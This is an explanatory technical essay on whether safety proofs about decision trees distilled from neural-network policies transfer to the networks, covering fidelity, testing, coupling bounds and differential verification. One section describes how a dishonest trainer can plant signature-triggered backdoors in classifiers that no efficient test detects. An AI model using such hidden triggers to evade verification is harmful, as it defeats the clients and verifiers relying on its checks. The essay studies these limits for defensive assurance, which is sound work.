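A second network also agrees with the tree on 99% of the tree's states, differing only at (3, 2), where it coasts. It stops exactly at the wall, closer than the tree does, following the same run as the policy that brakes only when d < v(v+1)/2. The first network crashes, even though both networks have the same fidelity to the same verified tree.

### Why counting disagreements can mislead

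Bastani and colleagues prove a general version of this point (Theorem 2.3) using the corridor problem from the first section. With 99 cells on each side of the start, the expert, which follows the best plan, earns 300 points. The policy that always goes left disagrees with the expert on one of its 100 decisions and loses all 300 points. The policy that always goes right disagrees on 99 and loses only α, a constant between 0 and 1. As the corridor gets longer, the always-left policy's disagreement rate shrinks toward zero but it still loses the whole reward, while the always-right policy disagrees almost everywhere and never loses more than α.

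A companion result, Lemma 2.1, shows that we would instead have to count the reward that the imitator's choice at each state it visits would lose if the expert took over from the next step. These losses add up to exactly the difference between the expert's total reward and the imitator's. The policy that goes left disagrees with the expert once and loses 300 points. The other policy loses nothing from its first 98 disagreements, because the expert could still turn round and reach the left end in time, and loses α from the 99th.

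This equation cannot replace the missing premise, because calculating the losses already requires knowing how the network behaves. We need to know how much reward it would earn from each state if it were in control. In practice, VIPER uses estimates of this reward from the network's training. The losses also measure reward, which may not match the property in the proof.

### What queries can rule out

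An engineer could try to establish the premise by treating the network as a black box, sending it states and comparing its actions with the tree's. Even if every action matches, the network may still differ from the tree at a state the engineer has not tried, and when the states are continuous, some always remain untested.

This is not just a logical possibility, because a network can easily represent such a difference. Let r(z) be the larger of zero and z, the function that each unit in a common network computes. Three units are enough to build a narrow spike in one variable:

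spike(x) = (h/w) · [r(x − c + w) − 2r(x − c) + r(x − c − w)].

The spike has height h at x = c and is zero at any point more than w from c. If we add it to the network's score for coasting, the network can switch from braking to coasting near c and behave as before everywhere else. However many states the engineer has queried, we can place c between two neighboring ones and make w small enough that the spike is zero at both.

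A narrow spike is also steep, with slope h/w, so a limit on steepness would rule it out. A *Lipschitz constant* L is such a limit, because the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. If the score for braking exceeds the score for coasting by m at a queried state, and L is a Lipschitz constant for this difference, then the network brakes at every state closer than m/L to that state.

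For example, suppose the cart's distance varies continuously and its speed is fixed. If m is greater than 1 at every queried state and L is 2 per metre, each query shows that the network brakes for at least half a metre on either side. Five queries, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 metres, are therefore enough to prove that it brakes everywhere from 0 to 5 metres.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables. At five queries per variable, n variables take 5ⁿ queries. The drones in Farooq and Iqbal's study observe 14 numbers each, which would take about 6.1 billion. The margin m also shrinks to zero wherever the network switches between actions, so the queries there must get closer and closer together. L has to be a proven limit, because the steepest slope in a sample may miss the spike. A limit can be calculated from the weights, but the network is then no longer a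 black box.

Other assumptions can make a finite number of queries enough. If the network is known to brake up to some whole-metre distance and coast beyond it, querying it at 5 and 6 metres for each speed is enough to confirm that its threshold matches the tree's. If the number of states is finite, the engineer can test them all, such as the cart's 84 states when it has four speeds and whole-metre distances from 0 to 20.

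*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses exhaustive checks of this kind to test short programs meant to explain parts of a language model. A small network first stands in for the part. If the stand-in matches the part on every input in a finite set, and a solver proves that the program matches the stand-in on the same set, then the program describes the part correctly on that set. One program, for choosing a closing quotation mark, agreed with the model on every example used to fit it, but the solver found a three-symbol input for which the program chose a double quotation mark and the model a single one. Another program, for brackets, passed the full check.

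### Differences that no efficient search can find

Even a clever search may have no realistic chance of finding a difference that somebody has hidden deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client can plant a *backdoor*, a mechanism that lets the company change the output for any input by altering the input slightly.

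Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the output. Otherwise the classifier behaves exactly as before.

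A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. No efficient procedure can do this if *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption. The result holds even if the tester can read the classifier's code, although the code may reveal the signature check.

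The second construction hides the backdoor itself from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This construction covers two specific kinds of network with one hidden layer, and it needs stronger assumptions. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find.

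A policy that chooses among a few actions is a classifier, so the first construction applies to it. An engineer could distil a tree from the altered network, measure perfect agreement and prove the tree safe, and no efficient further testing would find a state where the network acts differently from the tree. But the observation must be large enough to hold a signature, as a camera image is. The cart's two small integers have almost no room for one. The result also assumes a dishonest trainer, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden differences of this kind.

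Goldwasser and colleagues offer a partial defence that imposes smoothness instead of assuming it. Each time the client uses the classifier, it adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the outputs. This removes the effect of any alteration much smaller than the noise. More noise gives more protection but makes the classifier less accurate, and a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations. Averaging a policy's outputs this way would also create a new policy, which would need its own proof.

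### Perfect agreement on familiar states

Distillation can miss a difference between the tree and the network even when no one is being dishonest, because its data cover only some states. Suppose every recorded run of the cart starts at speed 3, either 18 or 19 metres from the wall. None of these runs passes through (5, 3), so the network that errs there stops safely in all of them, and the tree agrees with it on 100% of the recorded states. If the next run starts at 20 metres, the cart reaches (5, 3) and crashes.

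Many distillation methods use only states that the network visits. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) record 1,000 episodes for each game and fit trees and linear models to the network's choices, so that these simple models reflect what the agent does. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of their three networks took the same action throughout the recorded episodes. A tree with a single leaf would have perfect fidelity on those data, but it would give no evidence of what the network does in other states. *ReShap* reports fidelity and game score separately, which the corridor problem suggests is the right practice.

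Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified networks still match the originals on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to close brackets in the right order. They then simplified the part of each network that decides which earlier symbols to use. Even with this part reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

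Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It let the network use only the most relevant earlier symbol instead of a weighted mixture. On brackets nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better, so anyone who relied on the simplified version would have overestimated the original. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps between the original and simplified versions of networks trained to complete Java code when they tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

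These experiments concern simplified transformers, and a tree that imitates a control policy might behave differently. But the usual fidelity test has the same weakness, because it compares the tree and the network on states that resemble the training data.

Even new examples of the same task can reveal a difference. Somani looked for a small part of a language model that could choose closing brackets by itself. One candidate was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. A candidate selected on 512 prompts was still wrong on 1 of 256 new ones.

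### Flaws and repairs do not carry over either

A failed proof about the tree, like a successful one, is not a result about the network. For example, VIPER's tree loses the simple Pong game from a particular start state, but that state does not make the network lose.

Some flaws come from the form of the tree. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree learned to balance a pole by imitating a network that can apply any force within a range. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes. But each leaf outputs one fixed force, so the tree switches rapidly between forces where the network makes fine adjustments. A verifier that checked for abrupt changes of force would reject the tree for something the network does not do.

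Repairing a flaw that the tree copied from the network makes the tree a worse model of the network. Suppose the cart's network brakes only when d ≤ 4 and the tree copies this exactly. Fidelity is 100%, and the verifier finds that the tree crashes from (5, 3). The network crashes from there too. An engineer then raises the tree's threshold to 5. The verifier proves the new tree safe, and fidelity on its 100-step run drops to 99%, but the network still crashes from (5, 3), so the safety proof does not hold for the network.

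Something similar happened with Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of each few-second chunk of a streamed video. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) reports that Pensieve almost never chose two of its six quality levels. On a connection where one of these, 2,850 kilobits per second, was always the best choice, Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise jumped between a lower level and a higher one. A tree distilled from Pensieve did the same. The researchers repaired the tree by adding training examples of the neglected levels, and it then gave viewers about 1% better quality on average than the network. The tree improved because it no longer copied the network's flaw, which the network still had.

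A repair can also bring the tree closer to the network, if the flaw was a mistake in the imitation. Bastani and colleagues did not measure whether the test they added moved the Pong tree closer to the network or further from it.

### If the tree is the policy that runs

None of this affects safety if the tree itself controls the system, as Bastani and colleagues intend. The network is then used only to train the tree. Its flaws matter only if the tree has copied them, and a verifier can find them there.

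The remaining drawback is that the tree may perform worse than the network, though the loss is often small. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network, but it needed 9,757 nodes. The trees distilled from Pensieve and from a network that schedules traffic in a data centre performed less than 2% worse than the originals. The traffic scheduler's tree also made decisions about 27 times faster, so it could manage short transfers that would have finished before the network reached a decision.

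The problem arises when the network stays in control and the tree only stands in for it. Farooq and Iqbal want assurance about the drones' networks, but they state that they verify "a probabilistic abstraction, not neural policies directly".

### What the tree can still tell us about the network

High fidelity is still evidence about the network. If the network had a serious flaw in common situations, either the tree would copy it and the verifier could find it, or the tree would behave differently and fidelity would drop. A successful proof together with high fidelity therefore makes common flaws less likely, provided the property covers them and the sampled states resemble those the network will encounter. Both checks can miss rare flaws, like the one at (5, 3).

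Farooq and Iqbal also simulated 10,000 episodes with the networks in control. The drones collided in 0.2% of episodes, compared with the 0.3% that the model checker had computed for the trees. The figures for capturing all three targets were further apart, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. The simulations tested the networks directly, so their results would be just as informative about the networks without the trees. But the close match on collisions does suggest that the trees and the model built around them capture most of what affects collisions.

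A tree can also help researchers decide what to test. The first decision in the tree distilled from Pensieve depends on the quality of the previous chunk, which existing methods did not emphasise. The researchers therefore redesigned the network to feed this input directly into its output layer. The retrained network gave viewers 5.1% better quality on average in tests.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play Atari Pong from a list of the objects on the screen and the distances between them, then used VIPER to turn it into a tree. The tree compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball, which they had expected it to follow. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. In a sample of random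 play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%.

The tree came from the object-based network, so it could not show how other Pong agents play. But it gave Delfosse and colleagues the idea of testing ordinary deep networks, which they had trained separately on screen images, in a version of the game with an invisible opponent. The networks' scores fell to the level of random play, although they had easily beaten the visible opponent. Heat maps of what these networks attend to had not revealed this weakness, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

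The experiment shows that the deep networks rely on seeing the opponent. It is weaker evidence that they follow its paddle, because a screen without an opponent is also unlike anything they saw in training. An agent can play the game without that information. Delfosse and colleagues trained a new agent with the opponent removed from the object list, and it could play both versions.

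## How much assurance does measured agreement give?

High agreement between a verified tree and its network makes common flaws in the network less likely. An engineer who wants to rely on the network needs something more definite, such as an upper limit on the probability that it fails. A simple formula gives such a limit, but it requires far more agreement than distilled policies usually reach. Anyone who can measure that much agreement can usually test the network directly.

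### From disagreements to failures

We can compare the tree and the network by having each control its own copy of the same environment. Both copies start in the same state and receive the same random events. For example, if the cart's brake fails one time in ten, we randomly choose in advance the steps at which it will fail and use the same list for both carts. Probability theorists call this a *coupling*. Each copy on its own still behaves as it normally would, so its probability of failure is unchanged.

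As long as the two policies choose the same actions, the two runs are identical. If the network fails within H steps and the tree doesn't, the policies must therefore have disagreed at some step. This gives

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + P(the policies disagree at least once in H steps).

The probability of at least one disagreement is no larger than the expected number of disagreements, which is Hε, where ε is the disagreement rate averaged over the H steps. So if the tree fails with probability at most p, then

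P(network fails) ≤ p + Hε.

Similar bounds are standard in imitation learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger, gives one for costs that add up over an episode. An imitator that errs at rate ε on the expert's states can incur up to T²ε more total cost than the expert over T steps. One factor of T counts the opportunities to disagree, and the other arises because a single mistake can make every later step costly. The second factor disappears here because a failure counts only once per episode.

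### Whose states count

The rate ε must come from complete runs of either the tree or the network, with the same start states and horizon as the guarantee. The coupled runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the tree's run contains a disagreement exactly when the network's run does. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove this symmetry in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and use it to avoid the extra factor that usually appears when control passes from one policy to the other. The two policies can give different values of ε, because their runs may diverge after the first disagreement, but each value gives a valid limit.

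States from any other source can give a wrong answer. For example, the cart's network that coasts at (5, 3) matches the tree in every other state. If we compared the two policies on all 84 states, weighted equally, ε would be 1/84. Over eight steps, the formula would then limit the probability of a crash to 9.5%, but this network always crashes on the eighth step when it starts from (20, 3). VIPER's training data have the same problem, because they mix states from both policies and then reweight them.

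When disagreement is measured on the right states, the formula is exact for this network. Over 100 steps from (20, 3), the tree never crashes and the network disagrees with it once, so p = 0, H = 100 and ε = 0.01. The formula then limits the network's probability of crashing to at most 1. Since the network is certain to crash, no formula that uses only these three numbers could give a smaller limit.

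The same is true at much higher fidelity. Suppose the cart starts 20 metres from the wall in 1% of runs, and 18 or 19 metres away in the rest. Only the runs from 20 metres pass through (5, 3), so ε falls to 0.0001 and fidelity rises to 99.99%. The formula gives a limit of 1%, and the network does crash in 1% of runs.

The other network from the previous section coasts only at (3, 2) and never crashes, yet the formula also gives it a limit of 1 from (20, 3). The formula has to count every disagreement as a crash, because agreement alone doesn't show whether a disagreement leads to one.

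### Verifying a team of drones

The drone study by Farooq and Iqbal shows what the formula gives in practice. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and try to capture three stationary targets. At each step a drone stays still or moves one cell, and it can send one of 128 messages to any drone within 8 cells. An episode ends when the team captures all three targets or after 200 steps. The training reward is 10 points per target and 100 for capturing all three, minus 1 for each collision and a small penalty for every step.

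Trees fitted to the 14 numbers that each drone observes matched the networks only 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features, including distances to targets, messages received and progress through the episode. These raised agreement to 97.9% for a team of five. Each tree has about 1,800 tests.

They then translated the trees into a Markov chain for PRISM. Its start positions are random. At each leaf, the chain usually takes the tree's action but sometimes takes a random alternative, with a probability based on how often the leaf was wrong on held-out data. A model of all the drones together would be too large, so PRISM checks collisions for one pair at a time and adds up the results. A statistical model, estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes, represents the other drones.

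The chain for five drones met 16 of the 18 properties, and the computation took 52 minutes. It met all five safety properties, including a collision probability of 0.3% against a limit of 1%. The two properties it missed concerned performance. The team captured all three targets with probability 43.8% instead of the required 50%, and the drones took on different roles with probability 68.8% instead of the required 75%.

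The previous section gave two results from the 10,000 episodes that Farooq and Iqbal simulated with the networks in control. Their full comparison with the chain covers six properties:

| Property | Markov chain | Networks | Difference in points | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Crossing the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Keeping a minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
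| Capturing at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| Capturing all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinating a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

Farooq and Iqbal state the bound p + Hε as a proposition. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the second term alone is 4.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, they call the bound vacuous and rely on the simulations instead.

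The number 4.2 is how many times a tree would disagree with its network in an average 200-step episode. To keep the collision limit at 1% when the tree's own share is 0.3%, Hε can be at most 0.7%, so ε can be at most 0.000035. That allows at most one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions, but these trees disagree once in about 48.

### Weaker than the formula suggests

Even 4.2 is too low, because fidelity here describes one drone at a time. The coupled runs stay identical only while every drone's tree matches its network. With five drones, the chance that at least one tree disagrees with its network can be five times as high at each step. The second term then becomes 21, and the disagreement rate needed for a 1% limit falls to 0.000007 per drone.

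The value of p is also uncertain. It must be the probability that drones controlled by the trees collide, or an upper limit on that probability. The chain's 0.3% is neither, because the chain adds random actions and uses estimated neighbours, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that this figure is conservative. They suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, as in the interval Markov models described earlier, and expect this to raise the collision figure to about 0.8%. That would leave only 0.2 percentage points for disagreements between the trees and the networks.

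Their worst-case calculation for the neighbour model gives a larger error. A team of seven has 21 pairs, and they allow each pair an error of 0.08 percentage points, for a total of 1.68. That alone exceeds the 1% threshold, although they write that it leaves the collision probability well below it. For five drones, the same calculation adds 0.8 points to the 0.3% and gives 1.1%. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it allows each pair the 0.08-point shift they measured for the whole team when they halved the data for the neighbour model. But that shift isn't a proven limit on the error either.

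The simulations are reassuring, but the agreement is less close than Farooq and Iqbal report. They write that the safety differences all lie within the 95% intervals. In their table, all six differences are larger than the interval's half-width, although rounding could explain the first two. The chain and the networks therefore behave measurably differently. The networks did better than the chain in all six cases, so the chain understated their safety. Nothing guarantees that it would do so for another team, and the comparison leaves out two of the five safety properties.

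Farooq and Iqbal attribute the close match on safety to where the disagreements occur, since only 7% of them happen within two cells of another drone. But 7% of 4.2 is still 0.29 disagreements per drone in each episode, far above 1%. The other 93% matter too, because a disagreement far from any other drone can send the team into a situation that the trees would have avoided.

### How many samples it takes

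A better tree would not solve the problem by itself, because somebody also has to measure the agreement. If n independent samples contain no disagreement, the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate is the value of ε for which

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05,

or roughly 3/n. The same rule applies to failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the limits for trials without a failure as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

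Suppose we want the network's failure probability to exceed the tree's by at most 1% over 200 steps. Then ε must be at most 0.00005, and showing this takes about 60,000 independent states with no disagreements.

States from the same run are not independent, and treating them as independent can make ε look much too small. Suppose a network differs from the cart's tree only at (2, 0), where the cart is already parked and the choice of action doesn't matter. As before, 1% of runs start at 20 metres. Each of those runs spends 92 of its 100 steps at (2, 0), so ε is 0.0092. If we record 50 runs, there is a 61% chance that none of them starts at 20 metres. We would then have 5,000 states with perfect agreement, and the rule would give a limit of 0.0006, about a fifteenth of the true rate.

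Counting whole episodes avoids this. For each episode, we record only whether the policies disagreed at any point. If 299 independent episodes contain no disagreement, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of episodes contain one. The coupling argument uses this probability, so we no longer need the factor H. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to predict where a system can go. It summarises each run by its largest prediction error, so the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the horizon.

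| Largest allowed gap between network and tree | Independent states without a disagreement (H = 200) | Independent episodes without a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 12,000 | 59 |
| 1% | about 60,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 600,000 | 2,995 |

The episodes must have played no part in fitting or choosing the tree. VIPER's run on Pong, for example, produced 80 trees. Someone who used the same episodes to pick the best of them and to measure its agreement would need 735 episodes instead of 299, because at least one of 80 trees is more likely to show perfect agreement by luck than a single tree is.

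The drones' trees would fail such a test almost immediately. If disagreements occurred independently at a rate of 2.1%, only 1.4% of 200-step episodes would contain none, even for a single drone. No number of samples can bring the limit down to zero, because that would require a bound that holds at every state.

### Testing the network directly

An engineer who can run 299 episodes to compare the policies can also let the network drive for 299 episodes and count its failures. If there are none, then with 95% confidence the network fails in at most 1% of episodes. This test gives the same limit without a tree, a dynamics model or a proof.

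A direct limit on the network's failures is also easier to achieve, because harmless disagreements with the tree don't count against the network. If the tree never fails, every coupled episode in which the network fails must contain a disagreement. There are therefore at most as many failures as episodes with disagreements, so on the same episodes the direct limit is always at least as good as the one based on disagreements.

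*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns direct testing into an acceptance procedure for policies whose seller won't reveal the network. The buyer sends states and receives actions. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so a cart that always brakes would not pass. The procedure uses the number of failures to calculate an exact upper limit on the failure probability (the Clopper–Pearson limit) and accepts the policy only if this limit is below a chosen threshold. A policy can still pass after one failure, but a 1% limit then requires 473 episodes instead of 299. *CORE-RL* also repeats the test with noise added to the policy's observations and actions.

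The same calculation applies to the drones. A collision rate of 0.2% means about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, which gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, averaged over the five random seeds that Farooq and Iqbal used. The simulations alone therefore support the claim that the networks collide in fewer than 1% of episodes, while deriving a limit from the trees gives nothing useful.

The limit from direct testing holds only for the start states and environment in the test, and only if the episodes are independent. A simulator can ensure independence by drawing a new start state and new random events for each episode, as GS and colleagues require. Independence is harder to ensure with real robots. *Physical AI* warns that shared setups, shared operators or continuous operation can make trials correlated.

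### When the tree still helps

The tree has a clear advantage when the network can't be tested directly because letting it control the real system is too dangerous. Since ε can be defined over the tree's own runs, the verified tree can control the system while the network receives the same observations and we record what it would have done. After 299 episodes without a disagreement, we know with 95% confidence that the network's failure rate would be at most one percentage point higher than the tree's, even though the network has never been in control.

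One measurement of agreement also covers every property of the run at once. If the policies disagree in at most 1% of episodes, the network's probability of violating any property is within one percentage point of the tree's. Testing 18 properties directly gives 18 chances of a misleading result. A simple correction for this raises the number of failure-free episodes needed for a 1% limit on each property from 299 to 586, while the agreement test still needs 299.

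When failures are common, comparing outcomes can also help. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) tests pairs of policies on the same scenarios and counts how often one succeeds where the other fails. A scenario where both succeed or both fail adds nothing to the difference in their success rates, whatever actions they took. The paper accepts a policy that communicates less if the evidence shows that its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference policy's.

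For a distilled policy, a model checker can calculate the tree's failure rate exactly, so we only need to test how much the network's failure rate differs from it. The cart whose brake fails one time in ten crashes with probability 0.118 under the tree. If a network has the same outcome as the tree in each of 1,000 paired episodes, its crash probability is at most about 0.121. If we ignored the tree and counted 118 crashes in 1,000 episodes, the upper limit would be about 0.136.

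We can also use the tree to measure how much each disagreement matters. Calculating the sum of losses in the previous section required knowledge of the network, because the network took over after each disagreement. But Ross and colleagues' proof for such a sum works for any two policies, so we can let the tree take over instead. A model checker can then calculate how much each disagreement raises the probability of failure. If the network coasts at (3, 2), the tree can still stop the cart, so the increase is 0. At (5, 3), the increase is 1.

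These increases, added up over the network's own runs, give exactly the difference between the two failure probabilities in the modelled system. Measuring them can reveal rare dangers sooner than counting crashes. If in most episodes the network makes a mistake that raises the risk of a crash by one in a thousand, a few hundred episodes are enough to show the mistake but would probably contain no crash.

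### Agreement without labels

Using a simpler model is more helpful in ordinary classification, where checking whether an answer is right can take a lot of work. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use this approach to put an upper bound on the error rate of neural networks on new data. They train a second model, the *surrogate*, whose error rate they can bound, and then measure how often the two models disagree.

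Their Theorem 5 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate of the network ≤ error rate of the surrogate + B(k, m, δ),

where k is the number of disagreements on m new examples. The reasoning resembles the coupling argument with a single step. If the network is wrong on an example and the surrogate is right, their answers must differ, so the gap between their error rates is at most the true disagreement rate. The term B is an upper limit on that rate. It is the largest rate at which k or fewer disagreements in m examples would still have a probability of at least δ. For k = 0 and δ = 0.05, it is the same limit of roughly 3/m as before.

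Bazinet and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They set δ so that every limit holds with 99% confidence. The best results came from a simple surrogate, a network of the same design trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest.

| | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error of the network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
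| Limit with the best surrogate | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Limit with a compressed network as surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Best earlier method that applies to the unmodified network | 86.55% | 90.58% |

Random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so the earlier limits are almost useless. The new ones are informative, but they depend heavily on the surrogate. For the compressed network on CIFAR10, the limit on the surrogate's own error was 20.15%, so disagreement accounts for about 15 of the 35 percentage points. Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that a good surrogate can be hard to find for a very complex model.

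As with policies, testing the network directly gives a tighter limit on its error rate if the correct labels are available. A network that misclassifies 50 of MNIST's 10,000 labelled test images has an error rate of at most about 0.7%, with the same 99% confidence. Measuring agreement is still useful because Theorem 5 needs no labels for the m new examples. A person has to look at an image to decide whether the network was right, but a computer can check whether two models gave the same answer. Unlabelled images are easy to get, and all the labelled ones can still be used for training.

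This advantage mostly disappears for a policy in a simulator, because the simulator records crashes automatically. The advantage returns if a person has to judge each episode, for example if an expert has to decide whether a manoeuvre was acceptable.

Theorem 5 also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future inputs. Unlike an image classifier, a policy influences which inputs it receives next, and Ross and colleagues identify this as the reason standard statistical guarantees fail for imitation learning. If we applied the theorem to single decisions recorded while the tree was driving, it would bound the disagreement on one state reached that way, and only if the recorded states were independent. It would not bound the network's failures over a run in which the network drives.

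Theorem 5 does apply if each example is a whole episode, defined by its start state and its list of random events. These don't depend on the policy, and a simulator can draw them independently. An "error" is then a failed episode, and a "disagreement" is an episode in which the policies differ at least once. The theorem then gives the same limit as the coupling argument, and limiting the gap to 1% at 95% confidence again takes 299 episodes without a disagreement.

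## Can a bound on disagreement at every state carry the proof to the network?

Agreement measured on samples can bound how often the network fails, but it can't rule failure out. That requires a *uniform bound*, a proved limit δ on the difference between the two policies' outputs at every state in a region. The proof about the tree has an *action margin*, the largest change to the action at every step under which the proof still holds. If δ is no larger than the action margin, the proof also covers the network.

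### Why a margin is enough

Suppose the actions are numbers, such as forces or steering angles, so that we can measure the distance between them. Let π be the distilled policy, ν the network and f the dynamics model. Let I be a set that contains every start state and no unsafe state, and suppose that two conditions hold:

1. For every state s in I and every change e of size at most δ, the next state f(s, π(s) + e) is in I.
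2. For every state s in I, the network's action ν(s) is within δ of π(s).

The network then never leaves I. Suppose its run is at some state s in I. By the second condition, its action is π(s) + e for some e of size at most δ, so by the first condition, the next state is also in I. The run starts in I, so by induction it stays there.

The second condition covers only states in I, which is enough because the network cannot leave I without first violating the condition at a state inside it. For a finite horizon, the same argument works with a chain of sets, one for each step.

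A simple example is a system whose state is a single number x, with dynamics x′ = x + u, where u is the action and x′ the next state. The state must stay between −1 and 1. A program sets u = −0.5x, which halves x at every step. If a network's action differs from the program's by e, the next state is 0.5x + e, whose size is at most 0.5 + |e|. The action margin is therefore 0.5, and any network whose action is always within 0.5 of the program's keeps x between −1 and 1 forever. A network that always outputs 0 meets this bound, but it imitates the program poorly because x never moves.

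Under the program, x also converges to 0, and this property becomes weaker when it carries over. With a network within δ of the program,

|xₜ₊₁| ≤ 0.5|xₜ| + δ, and so |xₜ| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 2δ.

The first term vanishes with time, so x converges only to within 2δ of 0. We can't improve on this using δ alone, because the network u = −0.5x + δ settles at exactly x = 2δ.

*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) addresses this weakening for controllers that plan ahead by optimisation. A uniform bound guarantees only that the system converges to a region around its target, so the paper also develops error bounds that shrink as the state approaches the target. In the example, if the network's action is always within 0.2|x| of the program's, then |x′| ≤ 0.7|x| and x again converges to 0.

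Errors in the dynamics model reduce the same margin. If the real next state can differ from the modelled one by 0.1, the network may differ from the program by only 0.4. Continuous time reduces the margin further, because the two runs can drift apart between checks. *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) gives an explicit formula for the allowed difference between two controllers in this setting. The allowed difference shrinks exponentially as the time between checks grows.

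### Joining two networks into one

To prove a uniform bound, a verifier has to limit the difference between two policies over infinitely many states. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, do this for a large network controller and a smaller one that replaces it during verification:

1. *Join the networks.* Feed the same input to both and run them side by side. If the small network has fewer layers, add layers that pass its values on unchanged.
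2. *Subtract.* Add a final layer that outputs the difference between the two results. The whole construction is itself a neural network.
3. *Bound the output.* Use an ordinary network verifier to find the largest output over a region of inputs. Xiang and Shao call this number the model reduction precision, ρ.
4. *Verify the closed loop with the small network.* At each step, compute the set of actions the small network could take, widen it to allow for the large network, and compute where the system could go.

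The verifier analyses the large network once, in step 3. Without the small network, it would have to analyse the large network at every step of the run. The verifier must also confirm that the run stays in the region for which it computed ρ.

Xiang and Shao tested this on a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units, which they reduced to two layers of 5. They checked whether the controlled car keeps a safe distance for three seconds after the car in front brakes, during which the controller acts 300 times. The precision ρ was 1.0234, measured in the acceleration the controller requests, compared with a braking command of size 2 for the car in front. Computing the reachable sets took 12.4 seconds with the original network and 1.1 seconds with the small one.

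However, the published algorithm widens the small network's actions by only ρ/2, which is not sound. If the small network always outputs 0 and the large one always outputs 1, then ρ = 1, but widening 0 by ρ/2 reaches only 1/2. The correct amount is ρ. The experiment still shows how much time the method saves, but sets computed with ρ/2 may be too small to prove safety.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

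A verifier that approximates each of the two joined networks separately can greatly overestimate the difference between them. Suppose a unit computes 2x in one network and 1.9x in the other, for x between 0 and 1. If we know only that the first value lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1.9, the difference could be anything from −1.9 to 2. The true difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1.

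*Differential verification* tracks this difference directly. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built a tool for it called VeryDiff. It starts with a difference of zero, since both networks receive the same input, and updates the difference at every layer. If the networks' values before a layer are y₁ and y₂, and the layer has weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂, the new difference is

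W₁(y₁ − y₂) + (W₁ − W₂)y₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The others are small if the two networks have similar weights.

Each unit then replaces negative values with zero. If a unit's value is positive in both networks throughout the region, the difference is unchanged, and if it is negative in both, the difference becomes zero. If the sign can vary, VeryDiff uses an approximation that encloses every possible result. When the final difference is too large to prove the bound, VeryDiff halves the input region and tries again on each half.

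Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and for recognizing handwritten digits, each paired with a pruned copy that had some weights removed. VeryDiff proved the required bound in 150 collision-avoidance cases and 352 digit cases, compared with 121 and 175 for α,β-CROWN, the strongest general-purpose verifier. On the digits, VeryDiff produced about fifteen times as many proofs when it tracked the difference as when it did not.

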